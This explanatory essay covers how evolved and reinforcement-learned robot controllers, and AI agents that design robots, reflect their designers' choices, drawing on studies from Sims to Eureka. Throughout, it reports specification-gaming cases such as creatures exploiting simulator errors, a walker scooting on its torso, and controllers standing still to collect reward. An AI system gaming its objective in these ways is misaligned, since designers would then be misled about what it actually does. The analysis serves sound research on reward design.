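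Speed over the ground measures only the overall result, so a controller can score well using any method that moves the robot quickly, including methods the designer would have ruled out if they had thought of them.

Peter Krcah had a similar problem when evolving creatures to jump. Krcah first scored how high a creature's centre of gravity rose, and some creatures evolved into towers that stood still. To prevent this, Krcah then scored how far the block that started lowest got from the ground. Some creatures evolved a heavy head on a long pole. They kicked off, fell head first, and swung the foot of the pole into the air, reaching nearly ten times the previous score. Both scores used height as a sign of jumping, but creatures could gain height in easier ways.

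Lehman and colleagues describe other cases in which the weak point was the simulator, the order of the tests or the researchers' idea of what a machine could do. The last column of the table below is an interpretation, since people rarely write down such assumptions beforehand.

| Task | What scored well | What the researchers had assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated creatures had to swim | Twitching small body parts so fast that errors in the simulator pushed the creature forward | The simulated physics works at any speed |
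| Soft-bodied creatures had to cross the ground | Tiny bodies, which the simulator moved in coarser time steps, so they sank into the floor and it pushed them out | Small bodies need less precise physics |
| Neural networks had to learn which objects were food | Eating every second object, because food and poison alternated | Only a network that identifies the object can choose correctly |
| A robot arm with a disabled gripper had to move a box | Striking the box so that it forced the gripper open | A gripper that cannot open itself cannot grasp |

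### Walking without feet

A surprising result does not always mean that the score was bad. *Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014) describes a method meant to help a six-legged robot recover quickly from damage such as a broken leg. Before any damage occurred, a program used a simulator to build a stock of different gaits for the robot to try later. It classified each gait by the share of time each foot touched the ground, rounded to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent, which gives 5^6 = 15,625 combinations for six feet. For each combination, the program kept the gait that took the robot farthest in five seconds. After 40 million simulated trials, it had found gaits for about 13,000 of the combinations.

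One combination was zero ground contact for all six feet, included only because the grid covered every possibility. According to Lehman and colleagues, the team thought no gait could fill it. The program found one in which the robot flips onto its back and walks on its elbows with its feet in the air. The simulation ignored the first few tenths of a second, so any foot contact before the robot turned over did not count.

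The team wanted to describe how much each leg took part in a gait, so they measured how much its foot touched the ground. Foot contact corresponds to leg use when the robot is upright. In the elbow gait, the robot still uses its legs to move, but its feet never touch the ground, so the measure is zero for every leg.

The physical robot's equipment also reflected an assumption that the robot would stay upright. A depth camera on top of the body estimated how far the robot had walked. When damage made the robot flip over, the camera could register several metres of travel forward or backward. Cully and colleagues therefore counted any distance below zero or above two metres as zero. An elbow gait that worked on the real robot might have scored zero as a result.

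### A circuit with disconnected parts

In the 1990s Adrian Thompson, at Sussex, evolved an electronic circuit on a chip that software can rewire. The circuit used a 10 × 10 array of cells and had to distinguish a high-frequency signal from a lower-frequency one. Thompson tested every candidate on the real chip, not in a simulator, and after 5,000 generations one circuit did the job perfectly.

To find out how the circuit worked, Thompson disabled the cells that were not connected to its main part. The circuit got worse, even though those cells should have been irrelevant. Lehman and colleagues attribute this to a subtle electromagnetic influence between neighbouring parts of the chip. They add that the circuit depended on quirks of that particular chip and worked only at laboratory temperatures.

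Thompson (1997) wrote in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* that evolution was free to "explore beyond the scope of conventional design methods". A circuit that used unusual properties of silicon was therefore roughly what he had invited, not simply a sign that he had forgotten some physics. The result contradicted the ordinary engineering assumption that a part with no wires to the circuit has no effect on it.

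The circuit depended on one chip and one temperature because every test took place under those conditions, and a design that also worked elsewhere scored no higher. Testing each candidate on several chips at different temperatures would probably have favoured a more robust design, though perhaps a larger one.

### What the anecdotes leave out

Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose a "greatest hits" collection. The stories come from more than 50 researchers and many kinds of experiment, so such surprises are not confined to one careless laboratory or faulty simulator.

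The collection cannot show how often such surprises happen, because nobody counted the experiments that went as planned. Ninety surprises would be a lot in 200 experiments but very few in 100,000. Lehman and colleagues think the most common source of surprise is probably the gap between what people meant to select and what they did select. They know the field well but have not measured this, and they suggest a survey of researchers as a next step.

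Published papers underreport surprises because a researcher who finds an evolved creature scoring well by falling over usually corrects the scoring rule and reports only the version that worked.

Neither the collection nor the papers reveal assumptions that hold throughout a search. Sims's belief about motion became apparent because a falling creature contradicted it. If a designer assumes that all six legs should work alike and builds this into the network, every candidate's legs will work alike and nothing will look strange.

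### A robot that collected rubbish

People also make assumptions about how a task divides into parts. *Using emergent modularity to develop control systems for mobile robots* (Nolfi, 1996) compared a division made by a person with one that evolved. The robot was a Khepera, which has two wheels and is 5.5 centimetres across, fitted with a gripper. It had to find small cylinders in a walled arena, pick them up and drop them outside the wall.

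An onlooker would probably divide this task into exploring, approaching a cylinder, grasping it, carrying it to a wall while avoiding other cylinders, and letting go. The task is difficult because nearly identical sensor readings can require opposite actions. The robot should approach a cylinder and avoid a wall when its gripper is empty, but do the reverse when the gripper is full, although only one of its seven sensor signals has changed.

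Nolfi tried five neural networks. Each turned the seven signals into four commands, one each for the left wheel, the right wheel, picking up and letting go.

| Network | Structure | Numbers to evolve | Real robots that cleared the arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Sensors connect straight to the commands | 32 | 1 or 2 of 10 |
| Hidden layer | Four extra units between sensors and commands | 52 | 1 or 2 of 10 |
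| Recurrent | Two outputs feed back in as a simple memory | 60 | 1 or 2 of 10 |
| Divided by hand | One module for an empty gripper, another for a full one | 60 | 1 or 2 of 10 |
| Divided by evolution | Two competing modules for each command | 128 | 7 of 10 |

In the last network, each module calculates a command and a bid for control. Each of the four commands has two modules, and at every time step the module with the higher bid sets that command. This allows 2^4 = 16 combinations of modules, and Nolfi did not specify when any of them should be used.

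Nolfi evolved each network ten times in simulation, each time starting with 100 random candidates and running for 1,000 generations. In every generation, the best 20 candidates each left five copies with small random changes. Candidates earned points mainly for dropping cylinders outside the arena, and far fewer for picking one up. Nolfi then put the best controller from each run into the real robot, which had to remove five cylinders without making a mistake such as trying to grasp a wall.

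In simulation, every network except the direct one did well by the end, but the one with competing modules improved faster. Its advantage was much larger on the real robot.

Nolfi next found that the modules did not match the parts of the task that a person would name. One of the most successful robots used a single module for three of its commands and switched between two modules only for the right wheel. Both were active when it looked for cylinders, carried one, approached something or avoided something. The other evolved robots were similar in this respect.

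The switching was easier to understand from the sensor readings. One of the two modules took over when an object was within about 3 centimetres and not behind the robot, and ran the right wheel backward. The exact region where it took over depended on whether the object was a wall or a cylinder. Having two modules let the network change its response sharply where a small difference in the readings mattered.

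### Why the modules did not match the description

Nolfi uses "distal" for an onlooker's account of behaviour, such as "avoiding a wall", and "proximal" for an account of how the network responds to its sensors at each time step. Nolfi gives two reasons why a good way to divide up one may be a poor way to divide up the other.

The first is duplication. When nothing is near, the robot can drive the same way whether or not it is carrying a cylinder. The network divided by hand has separate modules for these two situations, so the same response has to evolve separately in each.

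Second, choosing between named behaviours can be harder than performing them. A robot with one module for avoiding walls and another for approaching cylinders has to identify the object in front of it, but its sensors can distinguish the two from only a few positions. When the correct action is the same for both, the robot can wait until it has moved to a position where its sensors can tell them apart.

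Nolfi concluded that designers who divide a controller by the behaviours they can see may be putting the boundaries in the wrong places. This is a reasonable warning, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of the boundaries. The network divided by evolution also had about twice as many numbers to adjust as the one divided by hand, and separate modules for each command. A fairer test would use the same competing modules and let a person decide when each takes control. Nolfi also tested only one division by hand, and another person might have made a better one. He suggested that the conclusion might apply mainly to neural networks.

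It also applies less to Genghis than to robots with modules for "approach" or "avoid". Most of Genghis's machines respond to the current angle or load of a single leg, which is already close to a proximal description.

Some of Nolfi's decisions are visible in the evolved network. Its modules belong to particular commands because Nolfi connected them that way. But someone who studied only the finished network and its score could not tell that Nolfi had also changed the training. The early robots rarely met a second cylinder while carrying one, so they did not learn to avoid it. Changing the training helped more than adding a penalty to the score, so Nolfi placed a new cylinder in front of the robot each time it picked one up.

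### From a controller back to its maker

A tripod gait hardly helps identify who designed an unknown six-legged robot's controller. Genghis's builders copied the gait from insects, the same robot later learned it, and Cully and colleagues wrote one by hand to compare with their evolved gaits.

A feature is evidence for a particular maker only if that maker is more likely than others to produce it. In an invented example, 95 per cent of one laboratory's six-legged robots use the tripod gait, and so do 90 per cent of everyone else's. Finding the gait multiplies the odds that the robot came from that laboratory by 95/90, or about 1.06. If 30 per cent of the laboratory's robots lift the left front leg needlessly high, compared with 1 per cent of other robots, finding this quirk multiplies the odds by 30. Good solutions are weak evidence because every designer working on the same task has reason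 to use them.

Quirks can mislead too. One of Krcah's swimming creatures had a small fin on its back that looked like a carefully placed ornament. Lehman and colleagues explain that the program could shrink a body part but never delete one. A large block that appeared early in the creature's evolution later got in the way of its movements. Mutations then reduced it to the smallest permitted size and moved it to where it did least harm. The fin does reveal a decision by the designer, but that decision was about how mutation worked.

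A feature can also have several causes at once. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved two-wheeled robots to drive towards a light, to see whether evolution would arrive at Braitenberg's simple wiring. Many of the robots spun towards the light instead. A very large share of the possible connection strengths produces spinning, while Braitenberg's solution needs a delicate balance, so a random search is likely to find spinning first. But spinning also worked better at high motor speeds, and spinning robots got stuck in corners less often, so an observer can't tell from the finished robot whether the encoding or the task favoured its spin.

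To separate the causes, a researcher has to change one and keep the others fixed. When Sims changed only the start of the scoring period, falling no longer earned a good score, which is good evidence that the original scoring had caused the falling. In Reeve's work on four-legged robots, turning the knees the same way produced a trot without any change to the scoring. The designer's habits are the hardest factor to isolate, because doing so requires several designers to work on the same tasks with the same materials.

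### Four AI designers and ten obstacles

*RoboBuilder* (Nehme, Nam and colleagues, November 2026) comes close to that arrangement. The robots' designers were four AI agents, programs that use language models to write, test and revise code. Two used Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and two used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. Each agent designed robots to cross ten obstacles, including a wall, a gap, a rope and a seesaw, at three levels of difficulty.

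All four had the same box of about 3,000 construction parts, the same instructions and the same simulator. Each agent had 30 simulations to find a robot that crossed an obstacle. If it failed, it got 30 more and could design a part for 3D printing. Each agent also wrote its robot's controller, a fixed list of timed motor commands that used no sensors. The researchers then built the successful designs by hand and ran them on real obstacles.

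The first simulator exposed some human assumptions, much as Sims's did. It relied on published data and estimates for the parts. Fifteen early designs passed in simulation, but none crossed the real course in 44 attempts. Tyres slipped and joints came apart. In a bench test, one type of connecting pin held 4.5 newton-millimetres of twisting force, while the simulator used a value of 24.5. After an agent revised the simulator using measurements and videos, 66 per cent of the designs that passed also worked in reality.

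Nehme and colleagues used an image-recognition model to measure how similar the robots looked. For each robot, they found the 50 most similar designs by the other three agents. Of these, 47 per cent were for the same obstacle, compared with the 10 per cent expected by chance. The obstacle therefore strongly influenced the kind of machine, whichever agent designed it.

The agents influenced the designs less than the obstacles did. Among the 50 most similar designs for other obstacles, 36 per cent came from the same agent, compared with 25 per cent by chance. Dividing each gain over chance by the largest possible gain puts the two results on a common scale and gives (47 − 10)/90, or about 41 per cent, for the obstacle and (36 − 25)/75, or about 15 per cent, for the agent. Both figures describe only how the robots look, so they do not show whether the motor programs have more of an agent's personal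 style.

The goal also affected how much the designers differed. When the agents had to make their robots for the easiest bridge as light as possible, all four designed the same compact car, weighing 166 to 176 grams. When the goal was speed, they chose different gears and drives, and their times ranged from 0.69 to 1.21 seconds. If a demanding goal has one obvious best answer, the resulting robot can reveal almost nothing about its designer.

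Other shared features remain unexplained. For example, 87 of the 120 final designs ran on wheels. Wheels may suit most of the obstacles, but the preference could also have come from the wheels in the box, the example car in the instructions, or the human texts that all four models presumably learned from. The study did not vary any of these, so its results cannot show which mattered.

### The first idea

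The agents differed more in how they reached a working robot. Nehme and colleagues grouped each run's designs into "ideas" by their appearance and parts, then repeated the analysis with the designs grouped by how the robots functioned.

| Agent | Tasks passed | Runs that passed with the first idea, by look and parts | The same, by function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 80% | 57% | 47% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 53% | 25% | 29% |
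| GPT-6 Astra | 77% | 40% | 43% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 77% | 53% | 50% |

Opus 5.5, the strongest agent overall, passed with its first idea in more than half its runs. Nehme and colleagues suggest that it started with better engineering knowledge, since trying more ideas did not predict success. This is plausible, but Opus 5.5's lead in passing with the first idea depends on how one defines an idea. If ideas are defined by function, GPT-6.1 Sol was slightly ahead.

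First designs also rarely worked. When the models had to produce a robot in one attempt, without a simulator, none passed more than two of the 30 tasks. With the simulator, Opus 5.5 needed a median of 8.5 simulations to pass. Its knowledge seems to have helped it choose a kind of machine worth improving.

A random search and a genetic algorithm, which had no such knowledge, used the same parts and the same number of simulations but passed none of the tests. However, these searches could only combine building steps that people had written, and all the resulting robots ran on wheels or treads. The agents could assemble the parts in any way the rules allowed, so some of their advantage may come from that freedom rather than from what they knew.

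The finished robot mostly reflects the obstacle it had to overcome. The designer's knowledge shows in how soon a workable idea appeared, which nobody can see in the robot. A record of the failed attempts would be better evidence about the designer than the robot is.

No task rewarded an agent for making a robot easy to build, and this omission shows in the finished robots. The median successful design had 114 pieces, 2.6 times the fewest used in any successful design for the same task. People took about 80 minutes to assemble a typical robot by hand.

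Each agent attempted each task only once, so a difference between two agents could be a lasting habit or chance. The Anthropic and OpenAI models also used different coding programs, which may have influenced their designs. Running the same agent on the same obstacle ten times would show how much its designs vary by chance. Repeating the study with few wheels in the box would show whether the agents preferred wheels or used them because they were available.

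## How much is specified when a robot learns to walk by reinforcement learning?

Engineers now usually train walking controllers by reinforcement learning, which, unlike an evolutionary search, improves a single controller by trial and error. A reward function scores the robot's behaviour many times per second instead of once at the end of a test. Designers still write this function and choose the simulated body, the ground and the rules for ending a trial.

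### How the training works

The controller is a neural network. Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, describe a fairly simple one for the A1, a four-legged robot of about 12 kilograms. A hundred times per second, the network receives 30 numbers: the angles and speeds of 12 joints, the body's roll and pitch, and whether each foot is touching the ground. It also receives its own previous output. From these it calculates a target angle for each joint, and a fixed formula converts the target into a turning force:

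torque = 55 × (target angle − actual angle) − 0.8 × joint speed

Each joint therefore behaves like a damped spring. If a joint is at rest 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) short of its target, the motor applies 55 × 0.2 = 11 newton-metres.

The training itself takes place in a simulator:

1. The network starts with random connection strengths, so the simulated robot jerks its legs about and falls.
2. At every time step, the reward function turns what the robot has just done into a number.
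3. The program estimates which outputs led to more reward than expected and adjusts the network to make them more likely. Later rewards count for less. In Fu and colleagues' set-up, a reward one second away counts for 82 per cent of its value, and one five seconds away for 37 per cent.
4. The trial ends when the robot falls or time runs out, and another begins.

Fu and colleagues used 1.5 billion time steps, or about 174 days of simulated walking, which took roughly 24 hours to run on a desktop computer.

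No simulator matches the real robot exactly, so designers vary the simulated physics during training. Fu and colleagues varied the friction of the ground, the load on the robot's back and the strength of the motors, among other properties. A controller that works across the whole range is more likely to work on the real robot.

Training has become much faster since then. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained two humanoid robots, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1, in 15 minutes on a single graphics processor. Training *nanoG1*, another walking controller for the G1, took 58.9 seconds, down from 6.1 hours for the project's first full walk. Designers still have to make choices, but faster training lets them try many more.

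Genghis already had ready-made leg swings when it learned its gait in 1990. These newer networks have to learn how to move every joint, but their designers help them in ways that do not appear in the reward function.

| Part of the set-up | Example | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the outputs | The A1's outputs are offsets from a standing pose | A network that puts out only zeros makes the robot stand |
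| Limits on the outputs | Most of the A1's joint targets stay within 0.4 radians of that pose | Moderate leg movements |
| End of a trial | The A1's trial ends if its body drops below 28 centimetres | Walking on extended legs |
| Commands | Seo and colleagues set the target speed to zero a fifth of the time | Standing still on request |
| Disturbances | Seo and colleagues push the simulated robot every few seconds | Recovering from a stumble |
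| Symmetry | Seo and colleagues add mirrored copies of the robot's experience | Left and right legs that move alike |

The designers have excluded crawling without including a term for it in the reward, by means of a rule that is easy to overlook: the trial ends as soon as the A1's body sinks. A robot that dragged its belly would therefore earn almost nothing, even if the reward were for distance alone.

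### Jumping and crouching on varied ground

Heess, TB and colleagues at DeepMind (2017) asked how much a simulated robot could learn from a simple reward if the terrain was varied enough. In *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, they trained three simulated bodies: a two-legged walker that could not move sideways, a four-legged robot and a humanoid. The courses contained hurdles, gaps, walls to walk around and platforms to pass under or jump onto. A program generated a new course for every trial.

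The reward for the two-legged walker was

r = 10v + 0.5n − |h − 1.2| − 10 × [h < 0.3] − 0.1u²

Here v is forward speed, n is 1 when the torso is upright and −1 when it is upside down, h is the height of the torso above the feet, and u² measures joint effort. The bracket equals 1 if the torso is lower than 0.3 and 0 otherwise. No term refers to an obstacle.

The walker nevertheless learned to jump over hurdles nearly as tall as its body, leap gaps and crouch under platforms. It did so reliably, whatever random values training started from. The four-legged robot learned to jump too, and to climb over some obstacles and walk around others.

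Crouching is the most striking case, because the reward slightly discourages it. Leaving effort aside, a walker standing upright in front of a platform earns 0.5. If it lowers its torso by 0.5 and moves under the platform at a speed of 1, it earns 10 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 10. The crouch subtracts 0.5, but the forward movement it allows adds 10.

The reward specified an upright torso at a particular height as well as forward movement. The designers also gave the network 50 readings of the ground's height, from 2 metres behind the walker to 8 metres ahead. They split the network into one part for the body and another for the terrain, which made learning much faster.

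The courses contain much of the specification. The designers gave no points for jumping itself, but a robot that earns points for moving forward has little choice but to jump when it comes to a gap. The height of the hurdles also mattered, because the walker had to clear some by chance before it could learn from success. It improved faster on courses where the hurdles gradually got taller.

The humanoid was much less reliable. Its gait varied considerably between runs with identical settings, and the results were sensitive to the reward, the rule for ending a trial and the starting values. Heess and colleagues obtained several good walkers for each terrain, but also gaits they called "entertaining but visually unsatisfactory". The study was done entirely in simulation, so it does not show which gaits a real machine could have used.

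### Three gaits from a penalty on energy

Fu and colleagues wanted to know why animals change gait as they speed up. A long-standing explanation is that each gait uses the least energy at certain speeds. Their reward for the A1 was

r = −20|v − v\*| − s² − w² − 0.04P + 20v\*

where v is forward speed, v\* the target speed, s sideways speed, w turning speed and P the power of the motors. The last term is a bonus for every time step before the trial ends.

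A robot that stands still earns −20v\* + 20v\* = 0, and one that flails earns less. This fits the training, in which the robot first learned to stand still and only later began to move.

The team trained a separate network for each of three target speeds. It compared these networks with a conventional controller that calculated forces from a model of the robot and used foot timings set by hand.

| Target speed | Gait that the network learned | Energy per metre, learned | Energy per metre, conventional |
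|---|---|---|---|
| 0.375 m/s | Walk, one foot after another | 30.7 | 87.0 |
| 0.9 m/s | Trot, diagonal legs together | 41.2 | 77.2 |
| 1.5 m/s | Bounce, with all feet off the ground for about half the cycle | 90.7 | 93.9 |

The real A1 used the same three gaits. In simulation, the learned controller used about 65 per cent less energy than the conventional controller at the lowest speed, 47 per cent less at the middle speed and 3 per cent less at the highest. The comparison somewhat favours the learned controller, because the conventional one was not designed to save energy.

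The energy term is a small part of the reward. If the published figures are in joules, the learned trot uses about 40 watts and loses 0.04 × 40 = 1.6 points per time step, out of a possible 18. The conventional trot would lose about 2.9. A difference of 1.3 points can still determine how the legs move, because nothing else in the reward favours one gait over another. Energy use depends on the robot's weight and leg length, so the penalty also makes the gait depend on the body, as it does in walkers with no controller.

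Without the energy term, the robot tapped its feet rapidly on the ground, which could burn out real motors. Even with the term, all ten attempts to train networks on perfectly flat ground produced tilted, unstable gaits. The three regular gaits appeared only after training on slightly uneven ground.

The team also chose the speeds. A single network trained for all speeds at once learned only to walk and trot. To get all three gaits into one network, the team had to train the three separate networks and then train a new one to copy them.

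Fu and colleagues also compared the A1 with animals by its Froude number, the square of its speed divided by the product of hip height and gravitational acceleration. The A1's values were 0.059, 0.316 and 1.110, close to those at which sheep change gait (0.05, 0.30 and 1.10). This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because hip height hardly changes and the Froude number therefore depends almost entirely on speed, which the team chose. The network contributed a sheep-like gait at each speed, which supports the energy explanation, though three speeds on one robot are a small test.

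### When the score contains the gait

Other designers put the gait into the reward. Siekmann, Godse and colleagues (2020) did this for Cassie, a two-legged robot, in *Sim-to-Real Learning of All Common Bipedal Gaits via Periodic Reward Composition*. They divided each foot's step cycle into a swing phase and a stance phase. During swing, the robot loses points for any force on the foot, so it learns to lift the foot. During stance, it loses points if the foot moves, so it learns to keep the foot planted.

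A single number, the offset between the two feet's cycles, sets the gait. If swing takes up the first half of each cycle, an offset of half a cycle means one foot should be in the air while the other is on the ground, and the robot walks or runs. An offset of zero means both feet should be in the air together, and the robot hops. Values in between produce a gallop. Skipping needs four phases per cycle instead of two.

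The network also receives two clock signals, one for each foot, so the finished controller still follows a schedule. Cassie's designers chose the order of the steps as explicitly as Brooks's group did when they built Genghis's walk machine. Training determined how the knees bend, the forces and how the robot recovers from a stumble, and the real Cassie learned to walk, run, gallop, hop and skip.

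Siekmann and colleagues had a practical reason for specifying so much. A reward for moving forward leaves so much open that the learned behaviour varies widely. Xing, Ree and Plancher (2026), in *MPC-Injection*, give a clear example with a simulated two-legged walker. Its reward was

r = (5 × c + 1) / 6

where c is the share of the commanded speed that the torso reaches, up to 1. Any robot that moves at the right speed earns the maximum of 1, whatever its posture. The walker learned to scoot along with the top of its torso on the ground. A four-legged robot with a similar reward vibrated its legs. Both scored well, and neither had a gait that an engineer would want on a real machine.

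### Sorting the terms

A reward function can specify a result, such as moving at the commanded speed, or a way of moving, such as keeping the feet parallel. Many published reward functions also contain terms that protect the motors. *Attention-Based Map Encoding for Learning Generalized Legged Locomotion* (2025) lists all the reward terms for ANYmal-D, a four-legged robot that learned to cross stepping stones and beams. The table below sorts its 14 main terms alongside those of three other reward functions.

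| Reward function | Result | Effort and wear | Manner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues, A1 | Forward speed, no sideways drift, no turning, staying up | Motor power | None |
| Siekmann and colleagues, Cassie | Forward speed, sideways speed, heading | Abrupt commands, torque, pelvis acceleration | Force on each foot during swing, speed of each foot during stance |
| *Attention-Based Map Encoding for Learning Generalized Legged Locomotion*, ANYmal-D | Speed, turning rate, not falling | Abrupt commands, joint acceleration, torque, hard footfalls, three limits on the joints | No shank contact, bobbing, rocking or slipping feet |
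| Seo and colleagues, G1 and T1 | Speed, turning rate, staying up | Abrupt commands | Foot height, default pose, parallel feet that do not cross, upright torso |

The number of terms in a reward is a poor guide to how much the designers specified. ANYmal-D's reward is the longest of the four, but half its terms protect the hardware and none sets the order of the steps. Cassie's reward is shorter but sets the order completely. Seo and colleagues call their reward minimalist, with fewer than ten terms where others often use more than twenty. About half of its terms still describe how a humanoid should hold itself.

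Some reward terms could count as either task or style. An upright torso may be part of a preferred style or a condition for not falling. *Attention-Based Map Encoding* lists shank contact under the task and hard footfalls under style.

The weights of the reward terms matter as well. The same paper gives a reward for a humanoid, GR-1, with a "no fly" penalty of 5 points whenever neither foot is on the ground. Moving at exactly the commanded speed earns 5 points, so the penalty cancels that reward while the robot is in the air. This discourages running, whereas the A1's reward had no term against long airborne phases and so allowed a gait that included them.

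### Terms that record a failure

Designers often add a reward term after seeing a robot do something they dislike. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) describes a four-legged robot whose earlier controllers pushed joints to their limits for a single time step. A penalty that adds up over time hardly discourages such a brief violation, so the designers gave the penalty a large weight. The robot had also scraped its calves along the ground when walking backwards, and penalties for thigh and calf contact stopped this. The reward also includes a gait term that favours a particular pattern of foot contacts.

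A robot can also exploit a reward by standing still. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning and Value Optimization for Challenging Quadruped Locomotion* (2025) describes a controller that is rewarded for placing its feet on targets, keeping them there, not slipping and moving smoothly. A robot that stands still does well on the last three, so the reward has an extra term to keep it from collecting those points that way.

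A penalty can also show what its designers think walking should look like. *Variable-Impedance Muscle Coordination under Slow-Rate Control Frequencies and Limited Observation Conditions* (2025) adds one penalty for walking with the knees bent backward and another "to prevent diversity of gait". The simulated robot could presumably walk with its knees bent backward, but the designers wanted a human-like gait, which the other reward terms did not require.

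These terms tell us more about the designers than the finished walk does. The penalty on calf contact shows that an earlier version of the robot tended to touch the ground with its calves, which isn't apparent from watching the trained robot walk.

### Copying recorded movement

Designers can give the robot an example of a good walk instead of describing one. For movements such as dancing, Seo and colleagues rewarded the robot for matching recordings of a person, and the real G1 then performed a dance lasting more than two minutes. The recording specifies the pose at each moment, in far more detail than any of the rewards for walking. The robot still has to learn the forces that keep it on its feet, since its weight and joints differ from the person's.

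A controller trained on enough recordings can follow movements it has never practised. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026) reported in *超越SONIC！人形机器人“小脑”的GPT时刻来了* that Humanoid-GPT, trained on two billion frames of recorded human movement, followed 92.58 per cent of unfamiliar movements, compared with 76.89 per cent for a simpler network trained on two million frames. The two differ in both the network and the amount of data, so these figures alone do not show how much each contributed. Humanoid-GPT's developers did not have to write a reward for each new movement, because it had learned from recordings of people making thousands of others.

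Xing and colleagues used training data to specify the gait. They kept the simple reward that had led to vibrating legs, but mixed in examples from a conventional controller that could already trot. When a quarter of the training data came from that controller, the simulated robot learned to trot in all five runs. When they replaced the trotting examples with bounding ones, without changing the reward or the training procedure, the robot learned to bound.

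When examples made up half or more of the training, the robot failed to learn a regular gait, apparently because it spent too much time on situations it could not reach by itself. The method also needs a working controller to copy, and someone has to write the objective for that controller. Xing and colleagues report that this took less than half a day per experiment, compared with the trial and error of tuning a 21-term reward. This saves work, but a person still supplied the preference for trotting.

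### Rewards written by language models

Since 2023, designers have also had language models write the reward. The best-known system is Eureka, whose procedure *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes:

1. A language model reads a description of the task and the simulator's code, and writes 16 reward functions as short programs.
2. A reinforcement-learning program trains a controller with each.
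3. The language model receives statistics on how each term developed during training, and writes an improved set.

According to *Weights or Skills?* (2026), Eureka's rewards outperformed those of human experts on 83 per cent of 29 simulated tasks. People therefore no longer need to write the reward terms by hand for many tasks.

People still have to decide what counts as success. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) notes that Eureka can refine a reward but cannot define good performance by itself. The human decision moves up a level, to choosing the measure for comparing rewards, which is closer to the fitness functions that reward only completing the task.

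A good score in simulation also doesn't guarantee that a robot will walk in the real world. With a reward that Eureka had found in simulation alone, a real four-legged Go1 robot moved forward at 0.0 metres per second. Nobody had varied the simulated physics or told the language model to keep the robot safe. A later system, DrEureka, also has the language model choose how widely to vary the physics, and its robots did walk in the real world. Language models also make familiar mistakes when they write rewards. *When the World Is the Test Suite* cites a generated reward for folding a chair that encouraged unfolding it, and another that produced pushing when the task was to pick something up.

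Some of the models' knowledge of rewards comes directly from people. In *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026), an AI agent improved a four-legged robot's walking over many rounds. It found its reward terms in publicly available code, then adapted and tuned them. A penalty that somebody added to stop one robot from scraping its calves could reach a new robot this way, even if nobody on the new project had seen the problem.

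Two projects from September 2026 combine language models with examples of movement. In *From LLM-Generated Specifications to Learned Quadruped Locomotion*, GPT-5.5 and Qwen 3.6 propose logical rules for what should happen and when, but leave the numbers blank. The team then uses recordings of an expert controller to fill in the numbers and remove rules that the expert regularly breaks. One version includes rules for particular gaits, while another leaves the gait open. So far, the team has tested both only in simulation. In *MimicAgent*, coding agents write a rough version of the movement instead of a reward, and the robot learns to follow it. People who compared the results preferred MimicAgent's to Eureka's, which is some evidence that a style of movement is easier to demonstrate than to score, even for a language model.

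### "Emergent" skills in large robot models

Large robot models learn from camera images, instructions and examples of many tasks. Researchers often call these models' abilities emergent, and a 2026 paper on one such model, *π0.7*, has "Emergent Capabilities" in its title. Unlike Brooks, these researchers usually use the word for an ability that appears once a model has had enough varied training.

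*Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes robots that were trained partly on videos of people and tested in settings that appeared only in those videos. The videos helped little when a robot's earlier training had been narrow, but nearly doubled its performance when that training had covered enough different scenes, tasks and robot bodies. The paper's explanation is that varied training leads the model to represent human and robot movements similarly.

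Nobody wrote a rule for translating a human arm movement into a robot's, so the transfer is a result of training. But people chose the mixture of data, and they suspected in advance that more variety would help. The working definition of emergence adds little here, because hardly any behaviour of a large neural network depends on a single connection, and almost everything would therefore count as emergent.

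Much of the design now happens in demonstrations. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the creator of a set of tests for these robots says that a person typically guides the robot through a task by remote control hundreds of times, and a model learns from the recordings. He had expected inserting a key and spreading peanut butter to require a sense of force, but robots managed both with cameras alone after more demonstrations. This counts against Brooks's view that touch is essential for skilled hands, at least for these tasks. The demonstrators choose how to hold the key, and the robot learns that choice along with the skill.

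General language models are a harder case because nobody built them for robots. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) report in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* that OpenAI's Astra has beaten the best specialised robot models at handling objects. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), Artificial Analysis tested general language models on a simulated G1 with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head.

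The ten tasks ranged from playing a tune on a toy piano to loading a dishwasher. For each, a model received a simple goal and five practice episodes, each in a new scene. It could keep only the notes and code it had written. It was then given ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts, and started each one with a copy of those notes and code.

| Model | Successful episodes out of 100 | Score with partial credit |
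|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 61 | 71.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 43 | 57.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 41 | 53.7 |

Astra succeeded in every piano, abacus and conveyor episode. But across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine. The practice episodes let the models write some of the control code that designers would once have written, but people still provided the tasks, the success conditions and the robot.

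Walking was the easiest part of the Artificial Analysis test, and every model got the robot to its goal in every navigation episode. The models probably did not all work out how to move the legs from a few practice episodes. Anthropic found in its own tests that language models mostly fail when they have to control a robot's joints directly, and that today's models cannot control a humanoid without a pretrained controller. The models in the Artificial Analysis test were therefore probably deciding where to walk, while a pretrained controller moved the legs.
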